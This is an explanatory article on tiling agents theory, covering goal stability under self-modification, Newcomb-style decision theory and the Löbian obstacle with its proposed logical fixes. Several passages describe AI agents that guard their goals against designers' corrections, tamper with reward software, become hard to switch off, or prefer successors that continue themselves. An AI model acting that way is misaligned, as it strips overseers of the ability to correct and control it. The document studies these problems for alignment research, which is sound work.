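# Tiling agents and the stability of goals under self-modification

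## What it means for an agent's goals to be stable

Tiling agents theory studies agents that build new agents much like themselves, or that become such agents by rewriting their own code. Either way, the new agent is called a "successor". The field's name comes from a comparison of such agents to floor tiles repeating across a plane (Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Tiling agents theory*, 2016). A property, such as a goal, tiles when it repeats down a chain of successors, each of which approves the next. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Marcello Herreshoff put the problem into formal logic in a 2013 paper.

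An agent that can edit all of its own code can also edit its goal. If changing a single line could replace a hard goal with an easy one, why would the agent leave its goal alone?

### Gandhi and the pill

The usual answer is a thought experiment, which appears in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, one of the pages Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory website Arbital between 2015 and 2017. Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. He knows what the pill does, so he predicts that he would murder people if he took it. He refuses because he judges that outcome by his present preferences, not by those of the future Gandhi, who would be pleased with the murders.

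The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of an agent with a pointless goal, which always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If it rewrote itself to want staples, the world would end up with fewer paperclips, so the agent, judging by its current goal, would reject the rewrite. It doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation to protect its goal or to build only successors that want paperclips, because it does both to get more paperclips.

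All this holds by default, but it may not hold if the agent gets a strange enough offer. If the maximiser could make a million paperclips by staying as it is, and a trustworthy stranger promised it a billion paperclips for turning itself into a staple maximiser, it would accept.

Arbital lists separate requirements for an agent to want stable preferences and to actually keep them. An agent will want them if it is a consequentialist, meaning that it picks actions by their expected outcomes, and understands how its own code leads to outcomes in the world. To keep its preferences, it also needs enough skill at self-modification to tell which edits lead where, or else enough caution to leave its code alone until it finds an edit it can trust. An agent that wants stable preferences but lacks the skill may accidentally damage its own goals, even though it would have chosen a safer improvement if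 it had known of one. Most of the formal work on tiling assumes that the agent already wants to preserve its goals and addresses the difficulty of establishing that a given successor will preserve them.

### Approving a successor, and approving no other kind

The properties that an agent might pass on to a successor include its goal, its way of handling risk, its way of forming beliefs and its rule for making decisions. The literature calls such a property reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would approve a successor that also has it, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve only successors that also have it.

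Arbital's *Reflective stability* separates the two with the case of a satisficer. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility passes a fixed threshold. Some invented numbers make the point. Say that a satisficer runs a factory, that its utility is the number of pumps shipped in a week, and that its threshold is 50. It is considering three designs for a successor:

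- Another satisficer with the same threshold, which the parent expects to settle on a plan with an 80% chance of 70 pumps and a 20% chance of 10. The expected utility is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58.
- A maximiser, which will find a plan with a 90% chance of 100 pumps and a 10% chance of none, for an expected utility of 90.
- A design that idles for most of the week and ships 20 pumps for certain.

The satisficer rejects the idler and approves the other two. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, since the maximiser's 90 passes the threshold just as the satisficer's 58 does, and the rule favours neither. Which one the agent builds may depend on which design it considers first. A maximiser facing the same list would choose only the 90, so once the chain contains a maximiser, it will not return to satisficers. Someone who chose a satisficer because it seemed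 milder may end up with a maximiser.

Causal decision theory fails even the weaker test. An agent using this theory judges an action only by what the action causes. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call it the modern academic standard. It fails in Newcomb's problem, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes. An alien called Omega, whose predictions have never failed, leaves the agent two boxes and departs. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B. Otherwise it is empty. The agent may take box B or both boxes.

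Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box, so p is the same in both cases and taking both is always worth $1,000 more. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes, but gets only $1,000 because Omega predicted this and left box B empty.

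If the same agent can rewrite its own code at 7am, and Omega scans that code at 8am before filling the boxes, then the rewrite affects what the scan finds. The agent will get $1,000,000 if its new code will leave box A behind, and $1,000 if it will take both boxes. By purely causal reasoning, the agent should write code that leaves box A behind, but an agent running that code is no longer a causal decision theorist.

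The rewriting agent still believes that it can't influence a scan Omega made at 6am, so it wants its successor to take both boxes in that case, and to take box B alone only if Omega's information dates from after 7am. This rather odd hybrid is called Son-of-CDT. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, every later agent in the line inherits the same 7am cut-off.

An agent that never expected to meet such a problem would have no reason to rewrite itself, but Soares and Fallenstein give a more realistic version. Two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A causal decision theorist treats its twin's move as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation, and compares 2p for cooperating with 2p + 1 for defecting. Both twins therefore defect and get 1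 each. Cooperators can do better even when the programs aren't identical. Against an opponent that makes the same move 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2, and programmers who know a system's inner workings might well predict it that accurately.

Some philosophers would not count the rewriting against the theory. James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, imagines a causal decision theorist named Rachel who admits she wishes she were the sort of person who leaves the $1,000. Joyce argues that she is wishing for the better options such people face, and that taking both boxes is still correct given the options she has. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it doesn't make the theory stable, because Rachel would still edit her own dispositions before Omega looked if she could.

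### Stable goals need not be good goals

Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him a murderer. A paperclip maximiser would just as firmly refuse a pill that made it care about people. Each goal is stable, the two are incompatible, and the argument for stability has no preference between them. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives a name to properties of this sort, which have several possible settings, any of which an agent would keep once it had it. (The name has "consistent" in it, but each setting is stable in the stronger sense, other things being equal.)

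The idea matters because a self-improving system would fix some of its faults unprompted but not others. Playing poker badly, struggling with general relativity and crashing on certain images all get in the way of whatever the system is trying to do, so it has reason to fix them. A paperclip maximiser has no such reason to change its goal, since wanting paperclips doesn't hinder it from making them, and becoming smarter only makes it better at doing so.

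An agent's prior, the set of probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence, can be stable as well as its goals. The agent will want its successors to have the same prior, or that prior updated on what it has since learned, because by its own probabilities those successors make the best bets. If the prior leaves it open to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomically large reward at a tiny probability, then learning more physics may not help. Decision theories can also be stable. Son-of-CDT appears to be, and so does updateless decision theory, a rule that chooses whatever looks best from the agent's beliefs before it made any observation, yet the two recommend different actions. Arbital's introduction to decision theory gives a silly example, the rule "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", which selects itself because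 Alphabetical Decision Theory comes before Causal and Logical.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the concept in a comment on the Arbital page but questioned what designers should do about it. They could work out the right settings and build them in, or they could build a system that defers to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach after reflection. Such a system would drop its interim prior or decision theory when people came to prefer another. He thought deference was much more promising, because a system meant to follow human values needs the same techniques anyway. The reply was that a system trained to predict human approval might settle on a compact rule that fits everything it has seen but fails on cases nobody had examined, such as Pascal's mugging. Christiano's proposal would still require stability, because the system's deference would have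 to survive self-modification.

### Which agents preserve their utility function

The Gandhi argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when the agent doesn't. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. Each action combines an ordinary move in the world with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. In a variant, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule that turns everything it has seen so far into its next action. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

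Their agents differ in which utility function they use to judge a future step, and in whose decisions they expect to guide it.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy that the agent expects to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Seeks the change |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
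| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent can get the highest total possible in the model by installing a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that earns its reward through a text interface and discovers that, because of a bug, one of the commands it can send resets its utility function to a constant 1. If the program scores the future hedonistically, it sends the command and no longer has any reason to play chess. At worst, it then acts only to survive and keep receiving its score, which makes it difficult to switch off.

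The ignorant agent does care about chess, but it predicts its future moves as though its present policy will keep choosing them. Editing that policy therefore doesn't change its forecasts. It has no reason either to rewrite itself or to refrain, and it can't foresee the harm a bad rewrite would do to its play.

For the realistic agent, the paper proves the result that the Gandhi argument needs. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then every later policy it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by that function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose a candidate for the next policy would act worse than the present one after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the candidate's expected utility is strictly lower, and an optimal agent doesn't pick it. The same reasoning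 then applies to whichever policy it does pick. In the chess example, the realistic program predicts that a future self with constant utility would play badly, so it leaves the bug alone.

Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that modifies itself only when the change brings a strict gain will never modify itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and showed that all its optimal policies still make only harmless changes. Their result is more useful for safety because it rules out bad optimal policies instead of showing that a good one exists.

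The theorem offers only limited protection. The realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it receives rewards for games it hasn't won. It will also defend a badly written goal as strongly as a good one, so it will resist designers who try to fix a mistake in the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes to avoid this resistance by replacing the original goal with a new one. Under the new goal, the agent takes the actions that would be good by the original, except that it accepts updates it would have refused. This removes the usual instrumental reason for guarding a goal, but it doesn't help if the original goal includes self-preservation as an end in itself.

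### Tests on language models

There is little evidence on how far any of this describes existing AI systems. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) by having them choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. They used 50 random sets of cards and six wordings of the question of whether to keep a cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike it, always chose to remove a cycle when the researchers pointed one out. However, preferences over game cards are quite different from final goals, and both models are now old.

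*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to the question by having language models rate futures in which one of their own preferences had flipped. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures that reversed their strong preferences, but the study found no sign that any model would actively resist such a change.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models about successors. In one scenario, the model has built a more capable replacement and will retire, with a backup kept. In 96% of answers, the models chose a successor that follows the human operator. In another scenario, no backup exists, and about 98% of answers gave the successor the model's own preferences, though the options did not include leaving the matter to the operator. The researchers then trained copies of the models on plain descriptions of what "I" refers to, with no wishes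 or values in the text. Copies that had learned to identify with their model family, their objective or their preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time, up from 4%. All of these results are answers to multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six, and they survived more than 100 revisions in the longest run. But Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, not what the models went on to do, and the underlying networks stayed the same throughout. The survival of these stated values is therefore weaker evidence of stability than the survival of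 a goal would be.

### The logic of trusting a proof

The theorem about realistic agents assumes an agent knows what each edit to itself will do. A real agent would have to work this out, and it can't check every situation a successor might meet, especially if the successor is smarter. It could instead try to prove something general, such as that the successor acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. This kind of reasoning requires a little mathematical logic.

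A theory begins with axioms, statements it takes as given. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The most important theory here is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. They cover addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if a property holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next, then it holds for every number.

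PA is about numbers, but it can also express statements about proofs, including its own. Giving every symbol a code number turns formulas and proofs into numbers, so "this is a proof of that" becomes a fact of arithmetic that calculation can check. The notation □φ stands for the statement, written inside the theory, that a proof of φ exists in that theory. A subscript names a different theory, so □_T φ means that a proof of φ exists in T. □φ is a different statement from φ. If φ is "this program never halts", then □φ is about the existence of a certain list of symbols, not about the program.

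A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example adds the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA. The enlarged theory is unsound because the new axiom is false. It is still consistent, because if the axiom led to a contradiction, PA could prove that no PA proof of 0 = 1 exists. PA would then have proved its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA cannot do this if it is consistent.

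An agent that reasons with such a theory can do damage without contradicting itself. Suppose that a successor may switch off a reactor's cooling only after proving that a certain computer search will finish and switch the cooling back on, and that the search is for a PA proof of 0 = 1. The successor proves from its axioms that the search will finish and turns off the cooling, but the search never finishes and the cooling stays off.

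A parent that intends to rely on its successor's proofs needs them to be sound, not just consistent. For each statement φ that the successor might act on, the parent wants the implication □φ → φ, meaning that if φ is provable, then φ is true. The collection of all these implications is called the soundness schema. A collection is needed because PA has no formula that means "true" for all of its own statements, so no single sentence of PA can express that everything PA proves is true. Löb's theorem determines which of these implications a theory can prove about itself, and they include very few of the useful ones.

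## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot trust its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) starts from an agent that acts only on proofs. The agent has a goal, G, and doing nothing leads to a harmless default outcome. It takes an action only after finding a proof that the action will lead to G or to the default. Otherwise, it does nothing.

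The example is a machine with two registers, each of which can hold a whole number. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the outcome is G, which is worth $20. Leaving the registers untouched is the default, which is worth $0. Any other setting costs $1,000, so a guess would have to be right more than 98% of the time to be worth making.

An agent that does the calculation itself has no difficulty. The two numbers are the solutions of t² − 8t + 12 = 0, which factors into (t − 2)(t − 6) = 0. The agent proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, then writes 2 and 6.

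### Handing the sum to a successor

Now suppose that the parent hasn't solved the equation and wants to build a successor to do it. Both agents reason in the same theory T, which is at least as strong as PA. Write Right(m, n) for the statement "m + n = 8 and m × n = 12". The successor searches for a pair of numbers and a T-proof that the pair is right, and it writes to the registers only when it has found both. The parent can read the successor's code, so it tries to prove that building this successor is safe:

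1. If the successor writes m and n, then a T-proof of Right(m, n) exists.
2. If a T-proof of Right(m, n) exists, then Right(m, n) is true.
3. So if the successor writes m and n, they add up to 8 and multiply to 12, which is G.
4. If the successor never writes anything, the outcome is the default.

The first line follows from the code, and the last two are easy. The problem is line 2, which is part of the soundness schema for the parent's own theory, T, and has to hold for every pair of numbers the successor might write.

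For example, the parent can calculate that 3 × 5 = 15, so it knows that Right(3, 5) is false. To be sure that the successor won't write 3 and 5, the parent must also rule out a T-proof of Right(3, 5). Such a proof would contradict the parent's calculation, so T would be inconsistent. The parent would therefore have to prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it can't do this in T unless T is inconsistent. The parent has no particular reason to expect the successor to write 3 and 5, but its rule requires a proof that the successor won't, and it can't produce one.

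Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that the parent needs general permission to leave actions to another agent, not just permission for one action. A machine considering rewriting its own code is in the same position, since it can't affirm that even the reasoning it used before the change is sound.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

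The argument about 3 and 5 works because the parent can check the sum by calculation. Löb's theorem covers every statement φ, including those that nobody can check this way. If a theory T at least as strong as PA proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can carry out the calculation.
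- **Axiom K.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
- **Axiom 4.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, but now as a statement inside T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which is possible because formulas have code numbers and a sentence of arithmetic can refer to its own number. For any φ, Gödel's method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

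Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | One direction of the equivalence |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Axiom K, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Axiom K, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Axiom 4 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
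| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the other direction of the equivalence |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false. The assumption is first used at line 7, and four lines later T proves φ. If φ is 0 = 1, the assumption amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and the table becomes a proof of Gödel's theorem.

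So T can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ. The parent can accept that a proof of Right(2, 6) would be reliable, because it can prove Right(2, 6) itself, but then it doesn't need the successor. Line 2 of its argument requires the implication for all pairs, including the wrong ones, and T can't prove that. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle: an agent that acts on proofs seems able to trust only successors whose mathematics is weaker than its own.

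### Each successor has to be weaker

A parent can get past line 2 if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA together with the soundness schema for PA. A parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in PA, because the implications it needs are among its axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since those implications are about proofs in PA, not proofs in T₁. Similarly, T₂ adds the soundness schema for T₁, T₃ adds the schema for T₂, and so on.

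A parent with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈. After a hundred generations the chain reaches PA and stops. The last agent can still write to registers, but it has no theory left on the ladder to give to a successor.

Each successor is also less capable than the agent that built it. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows back more and more copies of its parts. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height and that those proofs are reliable. For this, its soundness axioms have to cover formulas with variables, such as the height of the hydra or the pair m and n. An agent using T₁ could therefore act on a plan that relied on the general result, while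 its successor, using PA, would search forever for a proof.

Starting at a higher level doesn't help, even if that level is infinite. The ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the counting numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A theory T_ω that combines every Tₙ can prove each of them sound, but it can't prove itself sound. A parent using T_ω must therefore pick some particular n for its successor. If it picks a trillion, at most a trillion further generations are possible. A parent at ω + 3 can put off the choice for three generations, and one at ω × 2 can first drop to ω plus a trillion. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of successors ends.

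### Three requirements that conflict

The obstacle arises from requiring an agent to satisfy three principles at once. The Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve a successor much like itself, here one with the same theory and the same rule for acting. The naturalistic principle is that an agent should treat itself and its successors as parts of the world, and judge building a successor like any other action, by its consequences.

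Giving up any one of them removes the difficulty. Without the Vingean principle, the parent could run the successor's search in advance, see that it ends with 2 and 6, and check those two numbers. But the parent would then have to do all the successor's thinking, which is impossible if the successor is much smarter. Without the tiling principle, the parent could accept the shrinking theories and the finite chain.

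Dropping the naturalistic principle seems to be the simplest fix. The designers could give the agent a separate rule that lets it build any agent whose theory and rule for acting are exact copies of its own. The parent could then build its equal without proving anything about the results. People who believe that T is sound would have good reason to think the rule safe, though the agent couldn't prove that it is.

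The rule requires the designers to decide beforehand what counts as an agent and what counts as a copy. They must decide whether a successor with a faster way of searching for proofs is still a copy, and how to classify a short script that writes to the registers or a program that the agent sends to another computer. The agent has no argument that connects the rule to G, so it can't work out the answers from the rule's purpose or judge whether a different rule would be better. The designers would therefore have to foresee the kinds of change they had hoped to leave to the agent.

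### Barnacles

Even without the obstacle, the agent's rule would allow some successors that its designers wouldn't want. A successor can have other goals besides G, as long as it still guarantees G or the default. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call these extra goals barnacles.

Suppose a successor's goal is to have the right numbers in the registers, with the smaller one first. Anything that satisfies this goal also satisfies G, so the parent can approve the successor. The successor might then approve another that adds the condition of writing only on Tuesdays, and that one might approve a third with a further condition. If the conditions eventually conflict, the last successor will do nothing and earn $0. The rule allows this too, since the default is acceptable under it. G also doesn't limit electricity use, so the parent could approve a successor that writes 2 and 6 and then uses as much power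 as it can.

This rule has the same fault as the satisficer in the pump factory. It accepts any successor that passes and doesn't prefer one whose only goal is G. If the agent could complete the proofs, acting on them would be reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent that compared successors by expected utility would have some reason to reject an extra goal that lowered expected utility, but not one that left it unchanged.

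### Would a real system meet the obstacle?

In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his 2013 post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky rejected the interpretation "We think this Godelian difficulty will block AI". He meant the formalism as a model simple enough to show exactly where an obvious way of preserving a decision rule goes wrong, not as a design for a real system.

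Jonah Sinick, a commenter, asked why this model should resemble the systems people would actually build. He thought the Chinese economy was as good a model of something that improves itself while keeping its goal. He added that people constantly change themselves, and those determined to keep their goals mostly manage it. Yudkowsky answered that humans don't make billions of self-modifications in a row, so we can't infer from them that human-quality reasoning would be good enough for that.

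Benja Fallenstein developed this answer in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Fallenstein agreed that no realistic AI will prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, since it will be uncertain about too much. But small risks add up over a long series of rewrites. With a billion rewrites and a one-in-a-million risk at each, the chance of getting through them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. A risk of one in 100 billion at each rewrite would keep the total at about 1%. The only way Fallenstein knew to become that confident about a design was a formal proof checked by a computer.

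Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested starting from martingales instead of logic. Martingales are random processes that can keep the total risk down over very long periods by making failures tend to happen together. Muehlhauser raised this suggestion with Fallenstein, who thought martingales would allow slightly larger risks at some steps but that most steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments couldn't provide that confidence, because nobody can simulate beforehand how the AI will behave after an early rewrite, once it is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system.

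Muehlhauser also objected that formal verification scaled badly and that AI built on logic was far less capable than machine learning. Fallenstein answered that logic would be only one tool among several. The AI would prove theorems about its own parts as they would run on ideal hardware, and use probability for faulty transistors and the rest of the world. It could learn from experience that an image-processing method works, because it could recover from a mistake there, but Fallenstein would want it to be more careful with the code that checks future rewrites.

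This is a good argument for careful verification, but it depends on the number of rewrites. With a thousand, a risk of one in 100,000 at each step would give the same 1%. The argument also doesn't show that every verification will meet the obstacle. If the successor simply added and multiplied its two numbers before writing them, the parent could prove from the code that it will never write a wrong pair, without assuming that T is sound. The obstacle appears when the parent can't tell what its successor will need to work out and has to rely on the general claim that the successor's conclusions will be true. This is likely with a much smarter successor, and checks of particular behaviour don't cover it.

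Another suggestion is to keep the top level of the system fixed, so that the system never has to approve a replacement for it. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post inviting others to work on tiling, preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, beneath which the AI could still become very powerful. In 2013, Weaver had similarly proposed letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

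Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach by then and preferred to work with probabilities, but he doubted that a fixed level would be enough. If people don't know what algorithm the training has produced, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The learning rule might stay the same while what it has learned changes. A fixed top level would avoid the obstacle as long as it remained in control, but someone would still have to show that it does.

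The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem isn't real. An agent that reasons in a logic L must already believe that L is sound, or it wouldn't act on its own conclusions. It can hold this belief outside L, without proving it, and extend the same trust to anyone else's proofs in L. A commenter replied that the logic and the belief together form a new system, L′. The agent can trust others that use L, but not its equal, which uses L′. The author answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter if it produces only valid proofs in L. This answer holds for a successor that only proves things. But a successor that has to decide whether to build another agent will also need the belief, so the parent must trust L′.

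The difficulty remains if "knows" or "believes" replaces "can prove". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In the usual logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and in the usual logic of belief, agents believe that their own beliefs are true. Both kinds also satisfy the Löb conditions, so they become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. Fallenstein expected simple ways of reasoning with probabilities to have similar problems.

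## Logical methods for trusting an equal successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper sets four tests for a way past the obstacle:

- An agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, and their mathematics never falls below a fixed level.
- An agent that believes it would accept φ(n) for each number n also accepts the general statement that φ(n) holds for all n.
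- An agent can rely on its own program, so that knowing it would prove a statement is as good as having the proof.
- An agent trusts an outside system that reasons as it does just as much as it trusts itself.

An agent that reasons in PA fails the last two. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports success, the machine knows only that a proof exists. To accept the theorem, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

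Weaver showed that no consistent theory can pass the test about general statements as it stands, so a method can pass only a weaker version. Take a consistent theory S at least as strong as PA, and let φ(n) mean that n is not the code number of an S-proof of 0 = 1. S can prove that, for every n, it proves φ(n), because if n is not such a code number, a calculation confirms this, and if it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S passed the test, it would then prove that no number encodes an S-proof of 0 = 1. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

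### A ladder with no bottom

The chain from T₁₀₀ to T₉₉ and onwards ends because there is a lowest theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an infinite sequence of theories D₀, D₁, D₂, and so on, in which each Dₙ is PA together with the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. An agent using Dₙ builds a successor that uses Dₙ₊₁, and the sequence never runs out. According to Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to the next.

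Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let C be the statement that at least one of them is consistent. Each Dₙ proves C, because its soundness axioms imply that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent. The theory PA + C can then prove its own consistency as follows. By C, some Dₙ is consistent. That Dₙ contains PA and proves C, so PA + C is consistent too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like PA + C that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Every Dₙ contains PA + C, so every Dₙ is inconsistent.

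This argument works only because PA can prove that every Dₙ trusts the next. The repair blocks that proof by using ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory that is much stronger than PA. The soundness axioms of Dₙ now apply only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. For any particular n, such as 5,000, PA can check this condition by calculation, so an agent using D₅₀₀₀ still trusts a successor using D₅₀₀₁. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

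The repaired theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose that ZF were inconsistent and that the smallest number encoding a contradiction were 100. Then D₁₀₀ would be plain PA, D₉₉ would be T₁, and D₀ would be T₁₀₀. ZF can prove every theory in that finite sequence consistent, whatever the number is. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, D₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if D₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If D₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and conclude that ZF is consistent, which only an inconsistent ZF could do. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give a similar proof for a sequence that Albert Visser described in 1988.

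However, the repaired theories are unsound, because each Dₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add to each theory the assumption that ZF is consistent, all the conditions hold and each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. The argument with C then shows that the enlarged theories are inconsistent, so each original Dₙ refutes the assumption. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZF, and few mathematicians expect one. In the earlier reactor example, an agent using D₀ would turn off the cooling even if restoring it depended on a search finding a contradiction in ZF.

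The sequence provides endless trust. It also passes a version of the test about general statements, because an agent that proves its successor would prove φ(n) for each n can conclude that φ(n) holds for all n. But an agent using D₅ trusts D₆ and the theories after it, not D₅ itself. It also couldn't trust an agent using D₃, although that agent could trust it.

### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and the successor use the same theory. Call it P. Its language is that of PA with one more symbol, κ, for a whole number that the axioms leave open. P has the axioms of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

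κ > 0 and □_P φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

An agent that learns that P proves something may therefore believe it with κ lowered by 1, provided that κ isn't 0.

We can show by induction that everything P proves is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because the condition κ > 0 fails. Now suppose all of P's theorems are true when κ is 6. When κ is 7, the new axioms amount to the claim that whatever P proves is true with 6 in place of κ, which we have just supposed. The axioms are therefore true for 7, and so are the theorems that follow from them. The same step leads from any number to the next.

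Suppose an agent acts at time t only if P proves that the world will stay safe until t + κ. Its successor first acts at t + 1, so the successor needs a proof of safety until t + 1 + κ. The parent knows that the successor will have such a proof, but not what the proof will be. By the axiom, the parent can rely on the conclusion with κ − 1 in place of κ. The world will therefore be safe until t + 1 + (κ − 1) = t + κ, which is what the parent had to show. If κ is 0, the parent needs safety only at time t, which it can check directly. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, and so on indefinitely.

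Such an agent plans for κ steps, even though κ doesn't correspond to anything in the world. People can see that the plan is safe forever, because the agent's proof holds for every value of κ, but the agent can't draw that conclusion. It also can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can prove only that if κ > 0, then P is consistent. If someone told it that κ was 1,000, its successor would have to use 999, and the chain would be finite again.

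The agent can approve a copy of its own program, but it doesn't trust itself or others completely. It believes φ(κ) if it has a proof of φ(κ), but if it knows only that a proof exists, whether from its own program or from an outside system, it can conclude only φ(κ − 1).

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its equals may trust them too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a certain button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave the same choice to its next self, which runs the same code. If it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses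 the button.

An agent using an ordinary theory can't trust its next self's proofs, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects ordinary theories from the paradox, and that a good way past the obstacle mustn't bring the paradox back.

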